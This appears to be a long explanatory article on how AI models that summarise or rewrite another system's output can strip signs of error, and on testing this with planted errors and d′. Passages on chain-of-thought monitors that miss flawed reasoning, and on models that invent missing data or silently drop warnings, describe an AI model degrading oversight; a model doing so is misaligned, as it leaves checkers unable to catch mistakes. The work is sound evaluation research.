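# Keeping errors detectable when an AI reformats another system's output

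## What reformatting layers do and how errors show

In many AI products, one system produces a raw output and a second AI model cleans up, summarises, translates or rewrites it before a person reads it. The first system, called the upstream system, might be a speech recogniser, a measuring program or diagnostic software. The second model is the intermediary, and the person or model who reads the result and decides whether to accept it is the checker. Most intermediaries are language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues and can therefore rework almost any text on request.

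A sign of error is anything in a text that makes an error more likely to be noticed, such as two figures that disagree, a warning after the result, or a blank field that should hold a value. Wrong outputs often contain such signs, and an intermediary can remove them just by making the text shorter or easier to read, without adding any false statements.

Neumann and Singh argue in *Caught in the Cascade*, a 2025 position paper, that auditors examine the underlying model or the finished application but rarely the "middle layers" that change text between the two. Developers, deployers and users each see only their own portion of the system. "Middle layers" is a broader term than "intermediary" because it also covers stored memories and safety filters. The paper includes no experiments.

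### Cleanup, summarisation and rewriting

Cleanup fixes how a text is presented and is supposed to leave its content unchanged. A common example is tidying a speech transcript. *EuroSpeech* (2025), a collection of parliamentary recordings matched with their transcripts, includes an optional cleanup step in which a language model is told to delete speaker labels, annotations, procedural notes and timestamps from each page without altering the spoken words. In a test on one German session, the median share of wrong characters in the resulting segments fell from 12.3% to 9.7%. The deleted notes are clutter in a speech corpus, but someone checking the transcript loses the timestamps, which are the quickest way back to the recording.

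Summarising means selecting what to keep from a source. When a service breaks down, software engineers use summaries of its log, the running record a system keeps of its own activity, to understand what happened. *SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) tested 14 models on writing these summaries, using artificial logs built from 90 real incident reports. The logs averaged about 56,000 lines, and the reference answer for each was about 2,400 words long. The top-scoring models reconstructed the overall story of a failure well but were worse at tracing its detailed progress and supporting their claims with evidence from the log.

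Rewriting keeps roughly the same content but changes its form or audience. For example, a model might put a specialist's letter into plain language for the patient, turn a table of figures into prose, or use free text to fill in the fields of a form.

Real products mix these operations. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, distinguishes transcription, which should be faithful to what people said, from writing the clinical note, which requires judgement about what is relevant and what the writer can safely omit. An AI scribe that listens to a consultation and drafts the note does both, and the clinician who signs the note sees one fluent document.

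### Why anyone wants an intermediary

Much raw output is too long or too technical for anyone to check directly. AI agents are the clearest case. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a system that pursues goals autonomously, uses tools such as a web browser or a code executor, and runs in a loop, deciding each next step. An agent's transcript, or trajectory, is the sequence of messages, tool calls and results from one run. Dubois and colleagues advise researchers to read some transcripts in full, but consider it impractical to read all of them in a large collection.

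Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe a single run in which an agent tried to produce a machine-learning paper. It made 554 tool calls, handed work to 79 sub-agents and generated about 13 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need some 650 hours to read that much, and reviewers' time cannot grow as fast as transcripts do.

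A fair comparison is therefore between the intermediary's text and what the checker would otherwise have read, which may be nothing. Someone who stops reading a log at line 200 will miss a warning on line 40,000, so a summary that moves the warning to the top makes the error easier to catch. Rewriting can also help. *For the record* cites evidence that AI-written plain-language summaries of eye-clinic documents improved patients' understanding, and a patient who understands a letter may notice that it names the wrong eye. Pilditch and colleagues describe the danger as "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims".

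### One line of output, before and after

Suppose a program that measures how fast a web service responds prints this line:

> mean 412 ms, n=9, 3 runs failed, above calibrated range

An intermediary with instructions to produce readable prose writes:

> The mean response time was 412 ms.

The sentence is accurate, but it has lost three reasons for doubt. "n=9" means that the average comes from only nine measurements, so a few more could change it considerably. The effect of the failed runs depends on why they failed. If runs fail when the service takes longer than 2,000 ms, and the program leaves them out, the average covers only the faster runs. Counting the three failures at 2,000 ms each would raise it to 809 ms. "Above calibrated range" means that nobody has compared the instrument with a known standard at values this high.

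These details give an engineer reason to run the test again, though they don't prove that 412 is wrong. An engineer who sees only the sentence has no such reason. Checking the sentence against the raw output for false statements wouldn't reveal the problem, because the raw output supports every word. This kind of agreement is called faithfulness, and a faithful text can still leave out everything that would make a reader hesitate. Fourteen more words would have kept all three doubts: "over nine runs; three runs failed, and the value lies above the calibrated range".

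### Kinds of signs, and the edits that remove them

Signs of error come in roughly six kinds. Each is fragile because an edit that most editors would call an improvement can remove it.

**Contradictions** disappear when an intermediary merges two conflicting statements into one. *EmbGen* (2026), a method for reassembling collections of text, uses a prompt that tells a model to find conflicts and resolve them by a fixed order of priorities. Specific statements take priority over vague ones, and statements with numbers over those without, so "1000 requests per hour" is chosen over "limited requests". The rule is sensible on average, but it favors a precise wrong figure over a vague correct one. Models also drop contradictions without any such rule. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) planted two conflicting names for the same office-holder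 in a set of news articles and asked models for the name. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, gave a single name in all 2,400 queries with about 1,000 words of text, and in 2,385 of 2,400 with about 25,000 words. The prompt asked for only the name, which gave models little reason to mention the conflict. In a smaller set of runs without that restriction, models mentioned more of the conflicts but still missed a large majority.

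Data cleaning corrects **implausible values**. A body temperature of 370 °C in a patient's chart is so obviously wrong that nobody will act on it. An intermediary that changes it to 37.0 has probably guessed right, but if the sensor was broken, the chart now contains a believable reading that no one took. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026), a survey of AI data preparation, describes workflows in which models repeatedly detect and repair inconsistent values. Unless the workflow also records its repairs, readers can't tell repaired values from original ones.

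**Missing entries** are no longer visible once the intermediary fills them in. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed models a social-media post with 12,400 likes and no visible replies, and asked how people had reacted. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of 40 trials when it could answer in prose, and in all 40 when it had to complete a form with a required sentiment field. It never did so when the form allowed "insufficient evidence", but all nine smaller open models tested still invented answers in most trials. *Beyond human ears*, an article on the risks of AI scribes, lists a more serious kind of hallucination (plausible but incorrect model output), in which notes record examinations that never took place.

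*ParseBench-2* (2026), a test for document-reading software, classes a value invented in a blank field as a critical error and an omitted blank field as a minor one. That ranking is right for data entry, but the omission may matter more to a checker, because a form that arrives without its signature line no longer shows that the line was empty. Filling gaps with sensible averages causes problems too. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) notes that replacing people's missing body-mass figures with the average expected for them leads to an underestimate of obesity, since few averages are extreme, and makes the completed table look more certain than the data allow.

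**Warnings and hedges** disappear when someone asks for a shorter or more confident text, or when the new format has no room for them. In another of Usman's tests, GPT-5.5 had to describe a customer whose phone call nobody had transcribed. It never invented a quotation for the free-text quotation field, and wrote that none was available. But in the mood field, which had a fixed list of choices, it picked a mood 20 times out of 20, typically "frustrated", based on a high priority code and three earlier contacts.

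**Links to sources** include page numbers, timestamps, line references and citations. They make it easy to check whether a claim is true, but they are among the first things cut when a text is condensed. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) scores whether a system can point to the place on the page where it found each value, so that reviewers don't have to search the document. The top-ranked product comes from the researchers' own company. *TreeReader* (2025), a tool for reading academic papers, attaches a source reference to each key point in its summaries, and Transect links its labels for an agent's behaviour to the steps of the run that they describe.

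Cleanup is meant to remove garbled wording, but that wording can alert readers to an error. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that a cardiology clinic's Dutch-language scribe wrote the stomach drug pantoprazole as "plantenzorg", meaning plant care, which a doctor would recognise as a mistake. Errors that form sensible phrases are harder to spot. *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks* (2025) gives an example in which a speech recogniser turned "a few weeks or months" into "the new songs", which is plainly odd in its sentence, and "employers" into "lawyers", which doesn't stand out.

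Cleanup can turn an obvious error into a plausible one. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, give an example from medical dictation. The speaker said "oxiconazole", an antifungal. The recogniser wrote "oxyconosol", which is not a word, and a language model working from the text alone changed it to "oxycontin", an opioid painkiller. The number of wrong words stayed the same, but the transcript became much more dangerous for a pharmacist to use. When the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, corrected its own drafts without the audio, it introduced at least one error into 13–32% of the error-free drafts, depending on the collection of recordings. With the audio, the figure was 1–3%. The instructions differed between the two conditions, and some of the changes only affected spelling conventions. A second model that seldom edits did not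 show the pattern, so the result applies to models that edit heavily.

Systems vary similarly when they copy printed pages. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, scrambled letters inside words, printed the result and had 15 systems copy it out. Traditional character-recognition software never restored the original word. AI models restored it at rates ranging from 0% for Gemini 3 Flash to 58.6% for olmOCR-2, a model built for reading documents. Changing "prbolem" to "problem" helps most readers but is an error when the page is a legal exhibit.

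Cleanup generally does more good than harm. Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents*, compared systems that repair scanned text from old books and newspapers without access to the page images. The best system cut the character error rate from 2.3% to 0.5%, and leaving the text unchanged ranked last overall. The gains were smaller on text that was already nearly clean, where needless corrections were a recurring problem.

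### Where a model gets its editing habits

A language model first learns to predict text in general. Developers then shape its behaviour in further stages, together called post-training, which largely determine what the model treats as a good edit.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on inputs paired with the outputs it should produce. The winning team in the historical-text competition did this with about 10,000 samples, including scanned text it had deliberately damaged. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same request, with the better one marked. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one and limits drift by comparing the model with a frozen copy of its earlier version. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes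 high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent.

The marks and scores may come from people, an automatic test, or another language model with grading instructions, which researchers call a judge. After training, judges also grade outputs or search logs for misbehaviour. They can overstate their confidence, and people may find their mistakes hard to verify. A judge that rewards smooth, short text and has no instructions about caveats will train an intermediary to drop them.

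### Does the evidence survive, and does the checker use it?

The sentence about 412 ms misleads because it omits the failed runs, which even a careful checker can't recover from it. A text can also keep all of its evidence and still mislead if the checker overlooks that evidence.

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, used tax cases to separate the two problems. They inserted a sentence into each description of a taxpayer's situation that contradicted a stated fact. In one case, for example, a couple filed both jointly and separately in the same year. Models could return a sum or decline to answer. The four models that did well on the ordinary cases returned the same sum as for the uncorrupted case 63–76% of the time, without flagging a problem. When asked only whether the facts in the same texts were complete and consistent, these models flagged 75–83% of the contradictions.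 Using that check to block answers lowered accuracy on sound cases by at most about five percentage points, partly through false alarms.

The text was the same in both tasks, so the checker missed the contradictions because it failed to use evidence that was there. Asking it a different question recovered most of them, but would have recovered none if an intermediary had first reduced "jointly" and "separately" to one filing status. Detectability is how well a given checker can tell wrong outputs from right ones using the text at hand. It depends on whether the evidence survives reformatting and whether the checker uses it. When checkers see only the rewritten text, a test can show that they missed an error but not whether the intermediary had already removed the evidence.

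## Measuring whether an error can still be detected

Telling lost evidence apart from overlooked evidence takes a comparison. A tester gives a checker the raw outputs and, separately, the rewritten versions, and records how well the checker tells wrong from right in each form. The loss of detectability is the difference:

> loss = detectability from the raw output − detectability from the rewritten text

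A negative loss means that rewriting helped, as it does when a summary moves a buried warning to the top.

### Naming the checker

Detectability can be measured only for a specified checker. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* about a related practice, in which a person or a second model monitors the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They call a behaviour monitorable only for a given class of monitors, and only if such a monitor detects it more accurately than a simple baseline on held-out test cases.

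One of their experiments shows how much error detection depends on the monitor. Three models analysed code for security holes, and a jury of three OpenAI models acted as the monitor, grading each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. On DeepSeek-14B's analyses, the jury's grade matched the human grade 42% of the time, while grading everything "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. Across all three models, the jury marked only four of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. For instance, it accepted a claim that null characters hidden in a string would cause a memory overflow, although the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character.

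An independent expert then graded the DeepSeek-14B analyses from the same material. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the two sets of human grades agreed at 0.56, and the jury agreed with either set at about 0.15. The material therefore contained evidence that human graders could use but this jury didn't. If the jury had been the only checker, the errors would have looked undetectable.

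Detection rates also need to be compared with a baseline. In a second experiment, a monitor correctly judged whether a false claim of expert endorsement had swayed a model's answer in all 22 cases. A rule based only on the final answer was also right in all 22, so the result doesn't show that the reasoning text helped the monitor. Similarly, a checker who catches an error in a summary may know the subject well enough to have caught it without help from the summary.

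A description of a checker should include its instructions, because they can affect its accuracy. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) asked 12 models whether circuit designs written in the hardware language Verilog met their specifications. The default prompt asked for a verdict and then a reason. When Mahmud reversed the order and told models to trace the circuit's logic before deciding, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the same designs rose from 70% to 86%.

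Li and colleagues expect newer models to make better monitors, so testers need to remeasure any loss of detectability when the checker changes. They add that once a monitor may outperform human experts, testers can no longer certify it by its agreement with human labels and need another source of truth. Planting errors provides one, because the tester knows where each error is.

### Truth, faithfulness and calibration

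A wrong answer can be easy or hard to detect. Venkat and Anjali (2026) illustrate this in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* Someone asks how many of an organisation's sites in one state hold a certain chemical. A database query counts the rows whose location column names that state and returns 2. The true answer is 213, because staff stopped filling in the column years ago and the state now appears only in the site's identifier. The query ran normally and its arithmetic is correct, so the error is harder to detect than an answer of "−2 sites", which would be just as false but which nobody would accept.

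Faithfulness to the raw output also doesn't show whether a reader can still detect an error. The sentence about 412 ms was faithful but gave its reader no reason for doubt.

Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often a system is right. If a system is right 90% of the time, an intermediary can add "90% confident" to every answer and achieve perfect calibration. The label is the same on right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help a checker tell them apart. Conversely, Venkat and Anjali, writing about a confidence score that a commercial product attaches to its answers, point out that adding a constant to every score, or rescaling them all, changes calibration but leaves the answers in the same order. It therefore can't change the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and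 the product's score reached 0.624 on their first set of questions.

### Hit rates, false alarms and d′

A hit rate by itself is a poor measure of detectability, since a checker can reach 100% by flagging everything. Signal detection theory, which comes from research on perception, deals with this by using the false-alarm rate as well. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, give an introduction. Applied to checking, the theory imagines that each text produces some amount of suspicion. Wrong outputs produce more on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the checker flags any text that passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages:

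> d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84, z(20%) is −0.84 and z(5%) is −1.645. The formula assumes that the checker's levels of suspicion for right outputs and for wrong outputs form two bell curves of equal width. A d′ of 0 means the checker flags right and wrong outputs equally often.

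Here are three invented results for one checker:

| Text shown | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |
| Rewritten, version A | 50% | 5% | 1.65 |
| Rewritten, version B | 50% | 20% | 0.84 |

With version A, the checker catches far fewer errors but also flags fewer correct outputs. It distinguishes the two about as well as before, but its threshold for flagging is higher. If the tester lowered that threshold until false alarms were back at 20%, the checker would catch about 79% of the errors.

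Version B halves the distance between right and wrong outputs. Raising its hit rate back to 80% would mean also flagging 50% of the correct outputs. Both versions have the same hit rate, so the hit rate alone couldn't show which of them had lost evidence.

Version A still lets half the errors through, but new instructions to the checker could fix that, while version B needs the missing evidence restored. There is reason to expect shifts like the one in version A when people work with AI text. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that when analysts evaluate an AI recommendation, how much evidence they consider sufficient depends on whether the recommendation matches their own view. A fluent rewrite may similarly lower suspicion without removing any evidence.

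Mahmud's results show a bias in the other direction, toward rejecting designs. GPT-4.1 caught 98.2% of faulty circuit designs, and Claude Haiku 5.5 without extended thinking caught 96.5%. But GPT-4.1 also rejected 58.8% of the correct designs, while Haiku rejected 1.8%. A ranking by hit rate would put GPT-4.1 first, even though it is a much worse reviewer, with a d′ of about 1.9 compared with about 3.9 for Haiku.

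d′ becomes unstable when false alarms are very rare. Haiku's 1.8% false-alarm rate was two designs out of 114, and one fewer false alarm would have raised its d′ from 3.9 to 4.2. With no false alarms, the formula gives infinity. A common correction adds half an event to each count and one to each number of trials, but d′ then depends on the number of outputs tested. A checker with 80% hits and no false alarms gets a d′ of 2.8 from 20 wrong and 20 right outputs, and 3.4 from 100 of each. Skinner and Giesbrecht describe a related problem. A loss of sensitivity normally lowers hits and raises false alarms, while a more cautious threshold lowers both. If false alarms start at zero, they can't fall, and a tester can't tell whether the checker has become less sensitive or more cautious. The remedy is to include correct outputs that look odd enough to cause some false alarms.

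### What rewriting can and can't add

There is a mathematical limit on how much an intermediary can help. Let E stand for whether the raw output is wrong, R for the raw output and W for the rewritten text. If the intermediary works from the raw output alone, E can influence W only through R, which gives the chain E → R → W. The data-processing inequality then states that

> I(E; W) ≤ I(E; R)

where I is mutual information, the average amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

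Suppose half of all outputs are wrong, so a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty about each. The only sign of error is a warning that appears in 80% of wrong outputs and 20% of right ones. Reading the raw output then removes 0.28 bits of uncertainty on average. If the intermediary drops half the warnings at random, reading the rewritten text removes only 0.09 bits, and if it drops them all, reading the text removes none. Adding warnings at random doesn't help, and no other kind of editing can raise the figure above 0.28 bits.

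That limit applies to an ideal reader who has unlimited time and already knows what errors tend to look like. Real intermediaries can get around it in two ways.

One way an intermediary can make errors easier to detect is to bring in information from outside the raw output. It might rerun a program, listen to the original recording or know a fact that the checker doesn't. The chain above then no longer applies, because the rewritten text has a second source. Venkat and Anjali measured a gain from doing this. Their system answered each question five times, and they used the share of runs whose results agreed with the displayed answer as a confidence score. On the first set of questions, this score had an AUROC of 0.721, against 0.624 for the product's own score. On a second set, which they hadn't used to choose the method, the figures were 0.749 and 0.566. An intermediary that saw only the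 displayed answer couldn't have known the results of the other four runs.

Outside information has to be relevant to the error, though. All five runs could count the same abandoned location column and agree on 2 sites. Venkat and Anjali conclude that agreement can't supply a definition missing from the evidence, and that the data's owners have to provide it.

The other way is to make existing information easier to use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of an encrypted message. In principle, the message carries as much information as the plain text, since unlimited computing power could decode it. But a human reader can't use it until it is decoded, even though decoding adds no information.

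Xu and colleagues turn this into a definition. Let V be the set of prediction methods available to a particular reader, Y the thing to predict and X the text. H<sub>V</sub>(Y|X) is the smallest average penalty that any method in V can achieve, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what turned out to be true. H<sub>V</sub>(Y|∅) is the same quantity without the text. The usable information is the improvement:

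> I<sub>V</sub>(X → Y) = H<sub>V</sub>(Y|∅) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y|X)

If V contains every possible method, usable information equals ordinary mutual information, and rewriting can't increase it. Rewriting can increase it when V is limited to what an engineer could do in ten minutes. Xu and colleagues describe such an increase as a violation of the data-processing inequality, whereas *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the same measure to testing datasets, says there is no violation because processing creates no new information. The disagreement is about wording, since the inequality holds for mutual information and usable information doesn't have to obey it.

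A summary can help one checker and harm another. An engineer who stops reading a log early benefits from the summary, but a program that searches the whole log for warnings gains nothing from it and loses whatever it leaves out.

Testers can estimate how much usable information a rewrite removes by training the same kind of classifier twice to predict whether an output is right or wrong, once from the raw outputs and once from the rewritten versions, and comparing the average log loss on new cases. If the loss is 1 bit without any text, 0.6 with the raw output and 0.9 with the rewritten text, the usable information has fallen from 0.4 bits to 0.1. A large fall for a strong classifier suggests that the evidence is gone, though a better classifier might still find some.

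Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) show in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that reading a model's written reasoning can improve a monitor's best possible accuracy by at most √(2I) over seeing the prompt alone. Here I is the information that the reasoning adds about the behaviour in question, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the reasoning adds only 0.005 nats, even a perfect monitor gains no more than ten percentage points.

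Anwar and colleagues describe two problems that keep real monitors below that ceiling, both of which better monitors can reduce. A monitor may misread what the reasoning implies about the model's output, which they call an information gap. It may also understand the output but fail to recognise bad behaviour in it, which they call elicitation error. They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models.

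### A test with planted errors

To measure the loss of detectability, a tester starts with raw outputs known to be correct, plants an error in copies of some of them, and keeps unchanged copies as controls. The intermediary then rewrites all the copies without being told which ones contain errors.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test that plants errors in 30 scientific papers, 15 from astrophysics and 15 from machine learning. Each paper yields one clean copy and three copies with errors. Each damaged copy has four errors, one each in general content, mathematics, numbers and citations. Across the three copies, each type appears once at each of three levels: subtle, clear and blatant. Spreading the twelve errors over three copies keeps any one copy from looking absurdly faulty. The test has 357 planted errors rather than 360 because one paper had too few equations for the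 mathematical ones.

Setting the difficulty of planted errors takes some trial and error. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was so easy that the models caught nearly all of them, leaving no room to see differences. Making good errors required deleting text as well as altering it. The test didn't measure false alarms, so d′ can't be calculated from it.

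The error also has to be planted before the intermediary writes its prose. If a tester edits a number in the finished text, the intermediary has no chance to preserve or remove signs of the error. Venkat and Anjali planted several kinds of error by changing the database query, running it, and having the model write a new answer from the result, so that the prose matched the faulty data. When the planted error made answers cover only part of the question, the product withheld 70% of them, but the controls showed that it had already withheld a third of the same answers before the change.

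Some supposed errors are not errors. Mahmud found six "faulty" circuit designs that worked exactly like the correct ones and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. These six made up half of the missed faults in the full set of 120 designs, and Mahmud removed them from the main results.

Checkers then see the material in three forms: the raw output, the rewritten text, and both together. If they catch an error in the raw output and in the combined version but not in the rewritten text, the rewritten text lacks the evidence, and access to the original makes up for it. If they catch it only in the raw output, the rewritten text is distracting them from evidence they can still see. People remember errors they have already found, so each person should see a given item in only one form. A model can judge all three forms in separate sessions.

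The combined version needs testing because people and models don't always compare two texts closely. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, changed one qualifier in each of 80 passages, for example from "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent", and asked four models whether the altered passage kept the meaning of the original beside it. When the qualifier was the only change, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages. After another model reworded the surrounding sentences and left the altered sentence as it was, DeepSeek approved 60 of 77. Across the four models, the approval rate on matched passages rose by 23 to 60 percentage points. Kaliutau reviewed 24 rewrites and found a possible further shift in meaning in 20 of them, which should have given the models more reason to reject them.

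A short checklist of things to compare, such as frequency, scope and certainty, cut DeepSeek's wrong approvals to 1 of 78. This large drop may partly reflect a stricter threshold for approval rather than better detection. The only harmless change in the experiment was an added heading, and GLM 5.3 Flash with the checklist rejected it in 8 of 77 cases. Kaliutau didn't test how often models using the checklist would reject good paraphrases, so nobody can compute a d′ for ordinary editing from these results.

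The checkers should include an expert, a typical reader and at least one model. If only the expert catches an error in the rewritten text, the text still contains evidence of it. If everyone catches the error in the raw output but nobody does in the rewritten text, the rewrite probably removed that evidence.

The share of wrong outputs in a test affects its results. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews studies in which people search images for rare targets. When targets appear in 2% of images instead of 50%, people become less willing to report one, so both hits and false alarms fall. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of real targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%. If reading reports works the same way, a test in which half the outputs are wrong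 will overstate the hit rate in daily use. Comparing d′ is safer because it measures the ability to discriminate separately from the willingness to object, but a tester with enough time should also run a version in which errors are rare.

### Five outcomes to score

The hit rate doesn't record what the intermediary did to each error. Suppose a patient has a temperature of 37.0 °C and a pulse of 72, and the tester changes the temperature in the raw chart to 370 °C. There are five outcomes to count:

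| Outcome | What the rewritten chart has | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| Error kept and caught | "Temperature 370 °C" | Flags it |
| Error kept and missed | "Temperature 370 °C" | Accepts it |
| Error removed with notice | "Temperature 37.0 °C (chart reads 370)" | Can question the correction |
| Error removed silently | "Temperature 37.0 °C", or no temperature | Has nothing to question |
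| New error added | "Pulse 27" | Scored separately, caught or missed |

A new error can occur alongside any of the others, and in clean controls as well, so it needs its own count.

An intermediary can also keep an error but remove the signs of it, as would happen if the 412 ms figure were wrong and the intermediary had cut the note about failed runs. The table counts this as an error kept, usually one that the checker misses. Testers should record whether each item's original sign is still there, so that they can tell whether the checker or the intermediary was careless.

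If an intermediary can silently remove errors, the tester has to decide before the test whether accepting a corrected value counts as a miss. Suppose a thermometer reports 370 and the intermediary correctly changes it to 37.0. A nurse reading the chart should accept the value, but a technician who maintains the thermometer would miss a fault by accepting it. The tester therefore needs a separate hit rate for each purpose.

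A catch should count only if the checker names the planted error. A checker that guesses a circuit is faulty but sends the engineer to the wrong part of it helps much less than its hit rate suggests. Mahmud had models grade the reasons behind every correct "faulty" verdict, and a person checked the reasons that seemed false. In 94% of these verdicts, the stated reason matched the real fault. Llama 3.3 70B, however, flagged 74% of faulty designs but correctly explained only 41%.

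### How many errors a test needs

Small tests miss losses that would matter. Suppose the hit rate is 80% on raw outputs and 70% on rewritten ones, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the two conditions use different errors, the number needed in each is

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, and the 0.84 comes from the test's power, which is its 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A test with 30 errors in each condition would usually show no significant difference, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the intermediary was harmless.

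Comparing d′ takes a larger sample than comparing hit rates, because the false-alarm rates are also uncertain. If false alarms stay at 20%, the same fall in hits, from 80% to 70%, lowers d′ from 1.68 to 1.37. With 290 errors and 290 clean controls in each condition, the chance of detecting that drop in d′ is about 50%. Raising the chance to 80% takes roughly 610 of each per condition.

Using the same errors in both conditions usually reduces the number of errors needed. The analysis then depends on the errors that the checker catches in one form but not the other. If it catches 14% of the errors only in the raw output and 4% only in the rewritten text, about 140 errors are enough to detect the ten-point drop in the detection rate. Kaliutau used this design, and no complete pair went against the trend in the comparison between bare and reworded edits, so 80 passages were enough to show such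 large effects.

Asking the same model the same question again adds little independent evidence. When Mahmud drew five answers per design from three commercial models, all five agreed on 93–94% of the designs. Errors planted in the same document are not independent either. Venkat and Anjali allowed for a similar problem by recalculating their uncertainty with whole databases as the unit instead of single answers.

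### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

The main objection to testing with planted errors is that they are easier to catch than natural ones, and the evidence supports it. Mahmud compared the two on 42 circuit designs for which both kinds were available. The natural errors were mistakes language models had made when writing the circuits, and each artificial error changed a single operator. Twelve model reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural errors and 9 of 504 artificial ones. False alarm rates were similar, at 22% and 21%. Mahmud suggests that natural errors are harder to spot than a swapped operator because they sit in code that the model wrote to look right.

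Venkat and Anjali found a wider gap. The product they audited withheld 70–100% of answers with planted errors, depending on the kind of error, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model produced by itself. They had planted exactly the kinds of errors that the product's checks were designed to detect, and natural errors don't necessarily fall into those categories. They recommend reporting both figures side by side.

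If a checker misses an error that reads unnaturally, the result is still evidence that the checker is poor at finding errors. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a test of AI peer review, human raters read 50 of the contradictions that a model had inserted into papers. They judged that 34% didn't fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences and 8% sounded obviously AI-written. Such flaws should make contradictions easier to spot, but the review systems still did poorly. If a system does well on errors like these, it may be detecting the unnatural writing rather than the contradictions.

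Planted errors are more reliable for comparing systems than for predicting how many errors will go undetected. *DataTrace* (2026), a test of AI agents that diagnose faults in data systems, compared artificial faults with ten natural incidents. The two sets shared no fault families, yet three OpenAI models ranked in the same order on both. Better methods of generating errors may narrow the gap between planted and real ones. In *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (2025), three programs that find errors in tables scored about the same on model-generated errors as on real ones for nearly all the datasets.

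These results concern systems that look for errors, whereas a test of an intermediary compares two versions of the same text. The artificial quality of planted errors does not necessarily cancel out in that comparison. If a planted error has an obvious sign, rewriting can make it much harder to detect, so a test full of such errors could exaggerate the harm done by rewriting. A natural error like the count of 2 sites is almost undetectable to begin with, so rewriting can't hide it much further. Planted errors can also understate the harm if they are so blatant that checkers catch them even after heavy editing.

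The best safeguard is to test natural errors as well as planted ones. A tester can run the upstream system on tasks with known answers, collect its mistakes, and put them through the same three conditions as the planted errors. This takes longer because the tester has to wait for mistakes and confirm each one, but even a modest set shows whether the intermediary removes the signs that the upstream system's errors tend to leave.

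## Faithful summaries, added errors and silent corrections

Tests of summarising models usually measure whether a summary agrees with its source, which is simpler than measuring whether errors stay detectable. The measure comes from research on news and scientific papers, where testers assume the source is right. Intermediaries often work from a source that is wrong, and then a harmful edit can score higher than a helpful one.

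### Hallucinations and consistency checks

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020) divides hallucinations in summaries into two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article reports 40 job losses and the summary reports 400. An extrinsic hallucination adds information, possibly true, that a reader couldn't infer from the source, such as the name of the company's chief executive.

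Comparing thousands of summaries with their sources by hand is impractical, so researchers built automatic consistency checks. *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization* (Balachandran, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2022) describes two that were trained on summaries with artificial errors. FactCC is good at catching wrong names and numbers. Ent-DAE uses the grammatical links between words and also catches errors that span several sentences. Neither check's results closely matched human judgement.

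Balachandran and colleagues used both checks to grade a model that rewrites summaries to match their sources. Rewriting all of one system's news summaries lowered their FactCC score from 46% to 42%, while rewriting only those that FactCC had rejected raised it to 53%. Part of that gain is circular because they used FactCC both to select the summaries and to grade them, but the Ent-DAE score was also higher with the filter. Another system's summaries scored 81% before rewriting and 78% after, even with the filter.

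Model summaries have improved since then but still trail those of careful human writers. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human reference summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On a five-point scale, readers rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness. They rated GPT-5.4 and Claude 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human summaries for coherence, so coherence was a poor guide to faithfulness.

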